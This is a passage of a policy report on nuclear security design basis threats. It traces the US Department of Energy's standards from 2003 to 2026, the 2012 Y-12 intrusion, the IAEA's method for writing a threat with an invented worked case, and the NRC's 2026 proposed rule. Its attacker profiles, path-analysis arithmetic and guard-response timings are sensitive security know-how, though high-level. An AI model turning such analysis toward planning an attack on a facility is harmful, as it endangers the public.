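| Assumed attackers | More than in 1999, and most at sites with weapons | Significantly more than in 2003 |
| Against the Postulated Threat | Near the low end for weapons, well below it elsewhere | GAO published no comparison |
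| Cost | No official total; the department requested $134 million for fiscal year 2005 | $384 million to $584 million over several years for five sites outside the weapons program |
| Deadline | End of fiscal year 2006, though most sites expected to need two to five years | October 2008 |

The covering memo for the 2003 DBT caused confusion about the deadline because it made the DBT effective immediately but scheduled much of the implementation for 2005 and 2006. Many sites concluded that inspectors would judge them by the 1999 standard until then. One site was planning new operations under security plans that did not meet even the 1999 standard, and postponed the operations after the oversight office objected.

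GAO warned that some sites were at higher risk under the new DBT than under the old one. The department calculated risk by comparing the attackers' abilities with the site's defenses, so assuming stronger attackers raised the calculated risk even where the defenses had not weakened. A stronger DBT therefore makes a department look worse at first, which gives officials another reason to avoid one.

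GAO interviewed 105 guards at the five sites. Most rated their force's readiness as high, but 74 had no confidence that they could currently defeat the attackers in the 2004 DBT. GAO spoke to only about a tenth of the guards, so the exact proportions may not hold for the rest. At the time, a typical guard took part in a force-on-force exercise only once every four to six years. The department proposed to turn its guards into an "elite force" modeled on military special forces, but officials expected this to take about five years, which would miss the deadline.

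In November 2005, the department approved another revision of the DBT, *Design Basis Threat Policy (U)*. The watchdog group POGO later obtained an unreleased GAO briefing and reported that fewer than half of 11 sites would be ready by the 2008 deadline.

On August 12, 2008, about two months before that deadline, the department adopted a replacement called the Graded Security Protection Policy. The timing suggests that the department may have relaxed a standard its sites were about to miss. This is hard to confirm or rule out because both the 2005 and 2008 policies are classified, and the department's public notices of them do not give the assumed attackers, the costs or the deadlines.

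### Stopping thieves on the way in or on the way out

The 2003 DBT also specified how far attackers could be allowed to get. It defined three strategies:

- **Containment with recapture.** Thieves may reach the material but must not escape with it, and guards must recover it as soon as possible.
- **Denial of task.** Guards must stop the attackers before they finish a particular job, such as stealing a weapon.
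- **Denial of access.** Guards must stop the attackers before they get their hands on the material.

If attackers need four minutes to get from the fence to a vault and another five to collect the material and leave, guards who take six minutes to respond to a fence alarm can still catch them on the way out. The same guards would arrive two minutes too late to deny access to the vault. Containment can therefore work with fewer guards or weaker barriers than denying access, but it is useless against people who plan to detonate the material where they find it.

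In October 2001 the Secretary of Energy ordered every site to plan for denial. The sites did not finish their plans, partly because they disagreed about what the order meant. Some estimated that full denial of access would cost between $30 million and $200 million. An official at one site thought the testing alone would require up to 30 full-scale mock attacks a year. The 2003 DBT replaced the order and required denial only for certain assets, including any site that the Secretary designated as having a problem with improvised nuclear devices. By April 2004 he had not designated any.

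A site can also gain time by making the material harder to reach. One site bought safes that resist fire and explosions. Others considered guns that guards could fire by remote control from a protected room, and sensors that would detect attackers farther away.

The department took a similar approach to aircraft, which the NRC left out of its DBT. The department included aircraft in its 2003 DBT but relied on the military and other agencies to stop them. Sites had to consider storing material in ways that would limit the damage, and new buildings had to include features to limit it. A DBT can therefore include attacks that guards cannot defeat, as long as guards are not required to defeat them.

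### Moving the material to fewer places

Stronger attackers make every guarded building more expensive, so the new DBTs gave the department a reason to have fewer of them. It had a great deal to move, including about 50 metric tons of plutonium that it no longer needed for weapons, according to GAO's *Securing U.S. Nuclear Materials* (2005). At the sites outside the weapons program, consolidation was central to the plan for meeting the 2004 DBT:

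| Site | Plan | Effect on security | Status in mid-2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Move material from three areas into one by fiscal year 2007 | Would free over 100 guards and might save over $100 million | Ordered in November 2004 |
| Hanford, Washington | Ship most of its material to Savannah River by the end of fiscal year 2006 | Keeping it would cost about $85 million a year | Postponed in February 2005 |
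| Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory | Empty its only known Category I store | Would free guards for a neighboring laboratory | Emptied in May 2005, but other buildings might hold unrecognized Category I material |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Dilute its material between fiscal years 2009 and 2012 | Would avoid about $43 million a year | No formal agreement on who would pay, according to GAO |

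Diluting or converting nuclear material can reduce the number of attackers a site must be ready for, because the department ranks material partly by its form. The current table, in the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), puts five kilograms of plutonium metal in Category I but the same amount as an oxide powder in Category II. Uranium diluted to below 20% enrichment falls into the lowest category, whatever the quantity.

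The obstacles were mostly administrative. The office that saved money on guards was often not the one that paid to close a building or move its contents, and the trucks belonged to a third office. Hanford could not ship its material partly because Savannah River could not store some of it in its existing form. GAO wanted a single, funded plan for the whole department, but in 2005 the department responded with a list of separate efforts.

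### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium in a fortified building that opened in 2010. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences and reached the building's outer wall, where they painted slogans, splashed blood and hammered on the concrete. They were Megan Rice, Michael Walli and Greg Boertje-Obed (Oak Ridge Today, 2012). Rice was an 82-year-old nun. The activists had no guns and no help from an insider.

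The sensors detected the activists, but almost everything that should have happened next went wrong. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found "troubling displays of ineptitude in responding to alarms". False alarms were common at the site. A camera that should have shown the activists had been out of order for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance work, and the first officer to reach the activists was slow to take control of them.

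The Inspector General also criticized the site for relying too much on compensatory measures, which are temporary substitutes for broken equipment. If a camera fails, for instance, a site can send a guard to check each alarm. This is reasonable for a few days, but over several months it makes security depend on tired guards taking every alarm seriously, even after many false alarms set off by animals.

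In the path analysis of the invented reactor described earlier, effectiveness was 0.72. If the guards act on only one real alarm in three, the chance of a useful warning falls to 0.25 at the fence and 0.20 at the door. The chance of arriving in time is then 1 − (0.75 × 0.80) = 0.40, and effectiveness falls to 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32. That is lower than the 0.45 the same plant achieved against a larger and better-armed team when its guards trusted their alarms.

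The larger guard force and better weapons that a stronger DBT requires mostly help after guards have recognized an attack. Y-12 had prepared for trained, heavily armed attackers, and a site that can stop them should be able to stop three people with bolt cutters, provided its guards recognize the intrusion. Mock attacks are a poor test of whether guards will believe an alarm on an ordinary night, because the guards know an attack is coming.

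The activists never entered the building, and its walls might also have delayed an armed team. But such a team would have reached the wall with time to try to breach it. The government suspended nuclear operations at the site and gave its contractor 30 days to explain why it should keep the contract.

About a month later, the day before some guards were due to take a test, an inspector found a copy of it in a patrol car. The DOE Office of Inspector General opened another review, and officials rewrote the test.

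### The order in force today

The Department of Energy canceled the 2008 policy in November 2016 and went back to the name "design basis threat", according to its *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order*. The current text, the department's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)* (2016), was last changed in February 2024. It has a classified version and a less sensitive one, and the department publishes neither.

Briefing slides by the department's head of security policy list a "graded threat axis" (Hojnacke, 2021, *Office of Security Policy Update*), so the assumed threat still varies. The order also sorts assets into numbered protection levels. A revision in 2020 added a drone scenario, and the 2023 slides list a drone-only attack among the topics for the 2024 change (Hojnacke, 2023, *Office of Security Policy Update*).

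Since 2025 the Department of Energy has let some of its offices stop using the common design basis threat. *Office of Nuclear Energy Safeguards and Security* (2025) replaced it at the Office of Nuclear Energy's sites with local threat assessments, which set the number, equipment and tactics of the attackers each site must withstand. A site's security plan takes effect if federal officials raise no objection within five business days.

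In August 2026 the department extended local assessments to all its offices except the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons program and still starts from the DBT. Two sites with the same plutonium may now prepare for different attackers because they belong to different offices. Local assessments make some sense, since a remote desert site and a city laboratory face different dangers. But outside the NNSA, the federal official who approves the local threat results can also approve the security plan and accept the remaining risk, and both decisions are easier if the assumed attackers are weaker.

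The 2026 order did not cancel the DBT order, which was still on Fermilab's list of contract requirements that month, though Fermilab, a physics laboratory, is not part of the NNSA. Local decisions also need more outside oversight, but there may be less of it. Newhouse (2026), in *Oversight of nuclear material security cut back due to civil service reductions*, reports that GAO found staff losses had reduced this oversight and the NNSA had lost more people than it had recently gained.

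## The international method for writing a design basis threat, 1999 to 2021

Other governments adopted the design basis threat largely through the IAEA, which added it to its recommendations in 1999, twenty years after the NRC put one into regulation. *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), written by three staff members of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, describes how the ideas behind it then became part of a treaty.

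The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material had been in force since 1987, but it mostly covered material in international transport. In May 2001 a meeting of experts recommended strengthening it and adding a set of principles. The experts drew up twelve from the 1999 recommendations, and the IAEA's board adopted them that September. In 2005 governments wrote the principles into an amendment that took effect in 2016. Principle G bases a country's protection on its government's current evaluation of the threat, and Principle H calls for the graded approach. Neither requires a government to write a DBT, because it can evaluate the threat without giving operators a list of attackers to defeat.

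The IAEA's recommendations, INFCIRC/225, can also bind a country through supply agreements. All of Australia's agreements to supply uranium require both parties to apply the recommendations to the material, and some American and Canadian agreements have similar terms. The fifth revision, from 2011, lets governments base their requirements on a general threat assessment when the material is not sensitive enough to justify a DBT. Although this was the first revision since September 11, its draft never mentioned terrorists. Everton and colleagues explain that the existing provision on DBTs was already flexible enough to cover them.

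After 1999 several governments asked the IAEA for workshops on how to write a DBT. A draft prepared for the workshops became IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of the Design Basis Threat* (2009), which specialists from seven countries, including Russia and the United States, helped to prepare. It belongs to the agency's nuclear security series, which began in 2006 and now has over 40 publications, according to NTI's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS 21* (2025). The current edition, IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, came out in 2021. It covers cyber attacks more fully and adds a step for adapting the description of the attackers to a particular site.

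### Who takes part and what they collect

Under the 2021 method, a government assigns roles before analysis begins. The intelligence services, police, armed forces, computer security centers and nuclear regulator all contribute to a national threat assessment. Operators report suspicious incidents and local threats. They can also tell the regulator what a proposed DBT would cost them and how it would affect safety.

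The IAEA wants analysts to draw on several sources, including foreign incidents and attacks on other critical infrastructure. RAND did much the same in the 1970s when it collected past crimes, but the IAEA also asks analysts to include credible abilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. Analysts should judge both the honesty and the technical knowledge of each source. An honest informer who can't tell enriched uranium from natural uranium can't reliably report what smugglers have for sale.

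For each possible adversary, analysts then consider at least 20 attributes, as far as the data allow. Besides numbers and weapons, these include funding, local sympathizers, patience, willingness to die, and the ability to tamper with equipment before a supplier delivers it. The assessment describes people and what they can do, but leaves out specific plans for attacking a particular building, which come later.

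### From the assessment to the design basis threat

The lead agency first screens the adversaries. It drops those who could not cause consequences the government considers unacceptable, then considers dropping those with neither the motive nor the intention to cause them. The IAEA cautions against dropping a highly capable group merely because it seems uninterested, or any group because a site's existing defenses would stop it. If a group were dropped because of those defenses, the operator could later remove them on the ground that the DBT no longer required them.

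Next, the agency groups the remaining adversaries into types and gives each a set of attributes that could realistically occur together. It considers policy only at this stage. Caution about poor intelligence, or about how the threat may change over a plant's lifetime, tends to make the assumed attackers stronger, while cost tends to make them weaker. The government may also consider what it spends on protecting other dangerous materials, such as explosives and biological agents, and whether neighboring countries trust its security.

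This order improves on what the NRC did in 2003, when it ran its intelligence analysis and industry consultation in parallel. But the order alone does not stop cost from shaping the result. In 2009 the IAEA warned governments against understating the threat out of concern about costs, and it told the lead agency to document its assumptions and decisions. The 2021 guide has no such warning. It calls for a record of why each adversary was left out, but does not expressly call for a record of the policy adjustments, the changes outsiders would most like to check.

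The agency then adapts the attackers to the site's location, design and local dangers. It invites comments from other authorities and from operators but makes the final decision itself. The DBT is sensitive, so in 2009 the IAEA suggested that a government might also write a less sensitive version for people who need to know about the threat but do not normally handle secrets.

The IAEA now suggests a review every 12 to 18 months, whereas the 2009 guide left the interval to each government. An attack abroad, a change in the law or a new type of facility can prompt an earlier review. Because a full revision takes time, the agency also recommends agreeing in advance on extra measures for each level of alert. Such a system would have helped the US Department of Energy after September 11, when its sites improvised for 21 months.

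### When a simpler statement is enough

Writing and using a DBT takes skilled people at both the regulator and the operator, and a small hospital with one strong radioactive source is unlikely to have them. For such cases the IAEA offers the representative threat statement, which describes attackers in a similar way but with less rigor and without adapting them to a site. The regulator normally uses it to write detailed rules, such as a requirement for a certain lock or alarm. The choice between the two documents therefore goes with a choice about how to regulate:

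| | Performance-based | Prescriptive | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of attackers | DBT | Representative threat statement | Either, depending on the material or the threat |
| Who sees it | Regulator and operator | Regulator | Operators see any DBT that applies to them |
| Who designs the protection | Operator | Regulator | Each designs part of it |
| What the operator must show | That its protection works against the attackers | That it has installed the required measures | Some of both |
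| Best suited to | Severe possible consequences | Less severe ones | Countries with a wide range of sites |

The IAEA says governments should consider a DBT for theft of Category I material and for sabotage that could release a great deal of radiation. It also suggests considering one for less dangerous material if a known group intends an attack, if a very capable group's intentions are unknown, or if the intelligence is too poor to be sure. The last condition is useful because a government that knows little about its enemies may be tempted to use the simpler document instead of a DBT.

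Prescriptive rules are easier to check, since an inspector can see whether a lock is there. But an operator who hasn't seen the threat statement can't tell whether the lock would stop the attackers described in it. Under a performance-based system, the operator works with the regulator to turn the DBT into attack scenarios, with the routes, delay times and chances of detection used in path analysis. The IAEA also wants scenarios in which a cyber attack helps a physical one. It thinks a cyber attack alone is very unlikely to remove nuclear material from a building, but it could switch off the alarm.

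### Attackers above the threshold

The IAEA accepts that a DBT will leave out some credible attackers, an issue that led to years of argument and a lawsuit in the United States. Its explanation changed between the two editions. The 2009 edition set two limits, the DBT and a higher maximum. The operator had the main responsibility for protecting against attackers up to the DBT, and the government for stronger ones up to the maximum. Nobody would set aside resources to protect against attackers above the maximum, although existing defenses might still help.

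The 2021 edition keeps only the boundary between the operator's responsibilities and the government's. The government is now primarily responsible for every attacker above the DBT and should include these attackers in its contingency plan, which it coordinates with the operator's. This formally leaves no attacker outside the plans, but no government can plan to defeat every possible attacker, and the older edition acknowledged this more openly. A government that had to set a maximum would have to decide which attacks it would not plan for.

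The IAEA says that operators may lack the capabilities or resources to stop the strongest attackers, and that a government should balance cost and operational impact when it decides which attackers operators must stop. An operator's resources can therefore limit the DBT, even though existing defenses play no part in the earlier screening. This is close to the NRC's private-guard standard, except that the IAEA openly allows governments to consider cost.

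### A worked case

Take an invented country with a plant that makes fuel for research reactors and holds 40 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, eight times the Category I threshold. The regulator is writing a DBT for theft, and the national assessment describes three groups:

| Group | Usual size | Weapons and tools | Motive | Interest in the plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separatists | 6 to 8, once 14 | Automatic rifles, up to 10 kg of explosive, a few mortars | Political | None known |
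| Smugglers | 3 or 4 | Power tools, purchased malware, bribed employees; no guns | Money | A buyer has asked them for uranium |
| Protesters | 20 to 30 | Bolt cutters | Publicity | They have announced a plan to break in |

The IAEA's method does not let the regulator count existing defenses when it decides which attackers to include, so it cannot leave out the protesters on the grounds that they could never open the plant's vault. It considers their motive instead. They have broken into other sites, taken nothing and called the press each time, and the police are confident of that record. The regulator therefore leaves them out and records its reasons. The plant must still notice intruders with bolt cutters, which Y-12 failed to do.

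The separatists have shown no interest in uranium, but they stay in the assessment because they are capable, some of them have died in suicide attacks, and a bomb could serve their cause. The smugglers also stay in because they have the skills and may have a buyer.

The regulator describes an armed type of attacker based on the separatists, starting with eight attackers, and an unarmed type based on the smugglers. Combining the worst of everything would produce 14 gunmen with mortars, malware and a bribed employee. Fine built a group of this sort from RAND's data in the 1970s and considered it artificial.

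Policy changes the armed type in both directions. Because intelligence on the separatists is thin and the plant should run for 30 years, the regulator adds two attackers and a guard who gives them information. It removes the mortars, since guards can't stop a shell fired from a hill four kilometers away. The army takes responsibility for patrolling the hills. Finally, the plant stands on a river, so the regulator adds boats. Laid out like the IAEA's model, the main entries read:

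| | Armed | Unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes, in a single raid | Yes, in small amounts over months |
| Sabotage | No | No |
| Number | 10 | 4 |
| Funding | Low | High |
| Insider support | Passive, non-violent | Active, non-violent |
| Contributing insider | Security guard | Material handler |
| Tactics | Stealth and force | Stealth |
| Planning skills | Diversion; simultaneous attack by smaller groups | Knowledge of the layout; combined physical and cyber attack |
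| Willing to kill | Yes | No |
| Willing to die | Yes | No |
| Pathway | Road and water | Road |
| Weapons | Automatic weapons | Not applicable |
| Explosives | 10 kg | Not applicable |
| Tools | Hand and power tools | Hand and power tools; tools found on site |
| Technical skills | Explosive breaching; cutting communications lines | Operating plant equipment |
| Software tools | Standard | Malware |
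| Influence over suppliers | No | No |

The threats in the two columns require different defenses. More rifles and thicker doors help against the ten gunmen. An employee who removes 50 grams of uranium-235 at a time would need 100 trips to collect 5 kg, and frequent weighing and a second person in the room protect much better against that kind of theft.

The table also looks more precise than the reasoning behind it. The regulator based eight of the ten attackers on the separatists' record and added two as a precaution, but the finished DBT doesn't show this. Another regulator with the same evidence could reasonably have chosen eight attackers, or 14.

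### Britain's planning assumptions

Britain describes the harm, the required protection and the attackers in separate documents. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets a required protection outcome for each of its theft and sabotage categories, and the operator explains in its security plan how the site will achieve it. This system is performance-based, so two sites can meet the same standard with different security measures.

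A secret government document, the Nuclear Industries Malicious Capabilities Planning Assumptions, has long described the attackers. Its title describes a DBT well, since the government is telling operators what to assume rather than predicting who will attack. Because the document is secret, outsiders can't learn how strong the assumed attackers are, though they can learn how ONR ranks the material and roughly what protection has to achieve. They have to trust ONR that the required outcomes are demanding enough.

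Britain's most sensitive civil sites also have armed officers from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a specialized police force that the operators largely pay for, so the American argument that private guards can't have certain weapons or powers is weaker there. The division of responsibility between operator and government depends partly on whom a country allows to carry rifles, which is one reason governments want to set it themselves.

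### A minimum attacker for every country

Bunn and colleagues would limit that freedom with their proposed minimum of an insider, a modest group of armed outsiders, and the two working together. They would also have each government include every ability that attackers have shown in its own country or nearby, and plausible ones nobody has shown yet.

The paper's best evidence concerns insiders. In 2014 somebody sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear plant in Belgium, and the case was still unsolved when the paper was written. Investigators found that two people with access to the plant's vital areas had earlier left to fight for terrorists in Syria. Few people would have ranked Belgium among the most dangerous places to run a reactor. The paper also cites Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011 and devoted about 30 pages of his manifesto to nuclear and radiological terrorism. His attack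 is evidence that a peaceful country can produce a determined killer, but because he acted alone, it is weaker support for a minimum that includes a team of armed outsiders.

A minimum would also fix a weakness in the IAEA's method. A government with poor intelligence services will find few threats and, unless it chooses to be cautious, may write a weak DBT in good faith.

The case for national discretion is partly practical. The IAEA pointed out in 2009 that constitutions, weapons laws and the duties of the army and police differ between countries. Guards might be able to fight a team of attackers in one country, while another country would need soldiers to do it. Governments also know more about their own militants than an international committee does. And because the IAEA seeks consensus among its members, a common minimum might be so low that governments with stronger standards would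 have an excuse to relax them.

These objections are strong against a fixed number of attackers but weak against a list of attacker types. A rule could require every DBT for Category I material to include an insider, an armed team and cooperation between them, while letting each government choose the numbers and decide who fights the attackers. It would reveal no more than American regulations already do. But a government could count two people with pistols as an armed team, and other countries would not know because the DBT is secret.

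Peer review could help with that, if governments let visiting experts see enough of the threat. The IAEA ran 40 peer review missions between the 2011 revision and the end of 2019. But Bunn and colleagues found that only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for one in the previous five years, and only five had published any results from recent missions.

A minimum in INFCIRC/225 could become a condition for buying uranium, because the supply agreements that Everton and colleagues describe refer to that document. Governments might agree more easily to put the minimum in the IAEA's detailed guides, but there it would probably remain advice. The agreements don't refer to the guides, and Everton and colleagues doubted that governments could simply add the guides to them, because the guides may be too prescriptive to serve as law.

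## The NRC's 2026 proposal to change what defenders must prevent

A regulator can make a plant's job easier or harder by changing what the defenders have to prevent, even if the attackers they prepare for stay the same. The rule that the NRC (2026) proposed on June 26 would make the job easier for American reactors. It keeps the design basis threat, so most plants would still have to prepare for the same well-armed team, truck bomb and inside help, but the attackers could do more damage before the defense counted as a failure.

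The proposal responds to a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the NRC to revise its reactor security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". The proposal also covers drug testing and security clearances.

### From core damage to a radiation dose

Under the present rule, guards at a power reactor must prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of the spent fuel. The NRC would replace this with a duty to prevent any release of radioactive material that exceeds two dose values. Both come from the rules for licensing reactors, where engineers use them to judge how a design would cope with an accident:

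- 25 rem to a person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the land around the reactor that the owner controls, during any two hours after the release begins.
- 25 rem to a person at the outer edge of the low population zone, a thinly populated ring around that land, during the whole time the radioactive cloud takes to pass.

A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for biological harm. Twenty-five rem is five times what an American nuclear worker may normally receive in a year and about 40 times what an average American receives. It would not make most people ill at the time, but it would slightly raise their risk of cancer. In a footnote to its licensing rules, the NRC describes the figure as a reference value for evaluating designs, not an acceptable emergency dose for the public. The proposal would use it to determine whether a defense had succeeded.

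The NRC proposed the change mainly because "core damage" does not fit every new design. In some molten salt reactors, for example, the fuel is liquid, so there is no solid core to melt. A dose limit works for any reactor and is based on the harm to people outside the fence. The IAEA's idea of "unacceptable radiological consequences" rests on similar reasoning.

The NRC points out that existing plants would meet the new objective by continuing to prevent core damage, but the proposal would no longer require them to prevent it. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, about half of the core melted, but the containment held, and the NRC estimates that nobody at the site boundary could have received more than 0.1 rem. If saboteurs caused the same damage, the plant would have failed under the current rules but not under the proposal, which would allow a dose 250 times higher. This is Lyman's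 central objection, and he is right about what the text allows.

How much protection this change would remove depends on how well a containment survives an attack. Unlike an accident, an attack could include deliberate damage to the containment, such as sabotaging its valves or blowing open a hatch. A plant's analysis would have to consider what the attackers in the DBT could do to the containment, so an owner could not just assume that it would hold. But a plant that keeps its core intact would be safe even if that analysis were wrong. Owners do have their own reason to protect the core, since losing it would mean losing the reactor.

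The invented reactor from the path analysis example shows how the new objective could change a plant's score. Its attackers had to wreck the cooling pumps, and its effectiveness was 0.72. Suppose that losing the pumps would melt the core, but that the dose outside would stay below 25 rem unless the attackers spent another 60 seconds disabling the containment's valves. Under the old objective, an alarm at the inner door left the guards 170 seconds to respond, and they needed 180. The extra minute gives them 230, so all three sensors now provide a useful warning. The probability of interruption rises to 1 − (0.25 × 0.40 × 0.01) = 0.999, and effectiveness to 0.999 × 0.8 = 0.80. The plant, guards and attackers are unchanged, and the score rises only because the new objective allows the core to melt if the dose outside stays below the limit.

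### Achievable target sets

Each plant already lists its target sets, the combinations of equipment and actions that it cannot afford to lose. Under the proposal it would also have to identify which of them are achievable. A target set is achievable if it meets three conditions:

- The attackers in the DBT are capable of destroying or disabling it.
- Once the attackers can no longer interfere, the staff could not limit the damage in time to keep the release below the dose values.
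- Its loss would irreversibly lead to a release above those values.

The analysis has to include cyber attacks, and it may not assume that the guards win. It may count on an operator to prevent the release only if there is enough time to act, the attackers cannot interfere, the equipment is ready and the operator has trained for the task. The result then determines how much of the reactor security rule applies:

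| Result of the analysis | Consequence for the licensee |
|---|---|
| No achievable target sets, without counting on any active measure | Exempt from the rest of the reactor security rule |
| No achievable target sets, but only because of active measures | Must apply the rule, but may limit its program to making sure those measures work during an attack |
| At least one achievable target set | Must apply the rule in full |

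Active measures are actions that people or detection systems must take during an attack, such as spotting intruders, shooting at them or starting a backup pump. A small underground reactor that cools itself by natural air flow might qualify for the exemption if the attackers in the DBT could not break into it. If the same reactor needed an operator to open a vent within eight hours, it would fall into the middle group, and its owner would have to make sure somebody could still reach the vent. The large plants operating today would probably fall into the last group.

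An exempt plant would need no armed responders and no mock attacks. The rules on cyber security, drug testing, sensitive information and theft would still apply where relevant. Employee screening would also apply in a lighter form, without psychological assessments and with only brief guidance required on reporting odd behavior. The NRC compares this guidance to the public campaign "If you see something, say something".

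A good argument for the exemption is that thick walls still work when guards are tired or dismiss an alarm, as guards at Y-12 were inclined to do because animals at the fence often set alarms off. Walls may also hold up against attackers stronger than the DBT describes. The NRC would require applicants to consider safety and security together while they design a reactor, which it expects to be much cheaper than adding defenses later.

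However, the exemption would also use the design basis threat to decide whether a plant needs armed defenders at all. Until now, the DBT has mainly determined how strong a plant's defense must be. If the DBT is slightly too weak today, a plant may have too few guards, but they can still resist an attack, whereas an exempt plant would have none. For example, if a reactor's lid could survive 500 kg of explosive but not 700 kg, whether the plant needs guards could depend on a bomb size in a secret guidance document. If the NRC later raised that figure, the owner would have to add fences and guard posts to a site designed without them, which would give the industry a strong reason to oppose the increase.

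The exemption also doesn't account for threats the DBT omits. The DBT includes no aircraft or drones, so a reactor could have no achievable target sets and still be vulnerable to both. The separate rule on aircraft impacts is due to lapse in April 2027.

The NRC would let owners of some spent fuel storage sites stop applying the DBT and follow an existing, less strict rule instead. They could switch once the fuel is in dry casks and outside the protected area of a working reactor. The NRC reasons that the casks are robust and that there is no reactor left to sabotage.

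### Fewer fixed numbers, and more reliance on the police

A power reactor must currently have at least ten armed responders available at all times. The proposal would let each licensee determine its own minimum and record it in its security plan. Ten is an arbitrary figure, and it makes little sense to require the same minimum at a large plant with several reactors as at a single small reactor with few entrances. But an inspector can easily check that ten responders are available, while checking that a smaller number, such as six, is enough would require repeating the licensee's whole analysis.

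The NRC would also let a plant rely partly on the police or other outside armed responders, or entirely on them if the Commission approved. The plant would still have to detect the attackers and delay them until help arrived. It would also need a plan for times when the police were unavailable, and enough layers of defense that no single failure left it unable to stop the attack. The police would take part in tests of the plant's defenses but would not have to meet the NRC's training standards for guards.

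The hard part is delaying attackers until the police arrive. The attackers in the invented example need five minutes to get from the fence to the end of their task. If the police took 15 minutes to arrive in force, the plant would need barriers that delayed the attackers by more than ten extra minutes. Concrete and steel might do that for a small underground reactor, but it would be much harder at a plant with pumps, cables and control rooms in several buildings. In 1976 the NRC doubted that enough police could reach every site in time. Apart from citing better technology and designs, the new proposal does not explain what has changed since then.

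The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quotes Lyman's objection that local officers have other emergencies to handle and lack the training and resources to fight modern terrorists. A licensee cannot order a sheriff to send officers, and the proposal calls for agreements with the police that include estimated response times only "to the extent practicable".

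The change also weakens an old argument for limiting the DBT. The NRC has long left out attackers whom private guards could not reasonably be expected to defeat. If a plant may use police or other outside forces to meet the DBT, what private guards can defeat is no longer an obvious limit for it. The NRC has not proposed to include stronger attackers as a result.

Another amendment would replace "high assurance" with "reasonable assurance" throughout the security rules, including the one for plants with Category I material. The commissioners decided in 2016 that the two terms mean the same in practice and that security rules should not aim for zero risk. If so, the amendment changes nothing by itself. Whether the terms are equivalent is hard to check because the regulations attach no number to either, so they don't establish whether an effectiveness of 0.72 would be good enough. In a close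 case, though, a company would presumably find it easier to argue that its defenses gave reasonable assurance than high assurance.

### Category II and HALEU

Most of the proposal would relax requirements, but the part on Category II material would tighten some. This category matters more than it used to because many new reactors need HALEU, and large stocks of HALEU enriched to 10% or more fall into Category II.

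The NRC wrote its requirements for Category II material in 1979. After September 11, government studies found new weaknesses, and the agency ordered additional protection at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material. It issued no such orders for Category II material, because the only licensees holding it operated reactors that do not generate power, such as research reactors. In 2002 and 2003, the NRC sent those licensees letters confirming extra measures at each site, but it did not develop general requirements.

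As a result, a plant making ordinary reactor fuel had to meet new orders, while a company planning to handle a large stock of HALEU would be subject only to the 1979 rule, even though its uranium would be more useful to a bomb maker. The commissioners issued a memorandum on categories and fuel plant security in 2010, and in 2025 the NRC staff were still considering options for Category II.

The present rule asks for "early" detection of intruders and of any removal of material. The proposal asks for "prompt" detection of both. Section 73.67 gives no number of minutes for either word, so the change will mean little unless the NRC's guidance and inspectors give it a definite meaning. The other additions are more substantial. A licensee would have to:

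- keep the material in a controlled area and use barriers to delay a "bulk theft", including one in which the thieves bring a vehicle, for long enough that response forces can get in their way and help recover the material;
- check the criminal, work and education records of anyone who has unescorted access;
- give the police information about the site and make periodic training available to them;
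- review the whole system at least every two years;
- replace any broken equipment with a temporary measure that protects equally well, and not use that measure as a reason to postpone the repair.

The last item would have been useful at Y-12, where a camera was out of order for about six months.

Companies that already hold Category II material would not have to change anything, because the NRC considers their current plans good enough. The stricter rules would mainly affect newcomers. However, existing licensees would face new duties if they operate power reactors and store Category II or III material on site but outside the protected area. The NRC says this change is necessary for adequate protection.

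The Union of Concerned Scientists, which otherwise opposes the proposal, calls the change a "bright spot" and reads it as an admission that HALEU is more dangerous than the NRC had assumed. The NRC mostly describes the change as closing a regulatory gap and giving applicants consistent rules. The change keeps the existing categories, with their sharp cutoffs at 10% and 20% enrichment.

### Does the category now imply an attacker?

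The proposed rule for Category II comes close to describing a thief, although a material category is supposed to describe only the material. It refers to an "external adversary" who wants to take a large amount at once and may bring a vehicle. A company that moved from Category III to Category II would have to plan for such an adversary.

The outline lacks most of what a DBT would contain. The proposed text gives no numbers, weapons, tools or skills, and it does not refer to the DBT for theft, which still applies only to Category I. But a licensee cannot work out how long a door will delay a thief without making assumptions about the thief's tools. In the earlier example, the outer door held for 60 seconds normally and for 5 seconds against explosives. If the NRC does not set these assumptions, each licensee will propose its own and an NRC reviewer will accept or reject them. Two companies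 with the same HALEU could then plan for thieves with different capabilities, which no regulation would specify.

The NRC could describe the thief in what the IAEA calls a representative threat statement, without requiring Category I defenses. It could still fill the gap, because it has published a draft guide with the proposal and would keep the power to add or remove measures at individual sites.

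The outline also leaves out insiders. The new detection and delay requirements concern outsiders, and this part of the proposal relies mainly on background checks to protect against employees. That is a weakness because many known nuclear thefts involved an insider, though separate rules on accounting for nuclear material may help detect some of these thefts.

The standard for defenders remains lower than for Category I. They must slow the thieves down and help recover the material, but they do not have to win a gunfight. This is reasonable for uranium that a thief would still have to enrich, though it depends on the police finding the material before it disappears.

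### Letting plants attack themselves

Before proposing the rule, the commissioners voted in early April 2026 to end NRC-led mock attacks by 2028 and instead observe exercises that the plants run themselves. Nuclear News reports that the annualized hours for these inspections will fall from 287 to between 149 and 170, a cut of 41% to 48%. The NRC will also retire eight of its 11 security inspection procedures and move their most important parts into two new ones. It will inspect cyber security every three years instead of every two.

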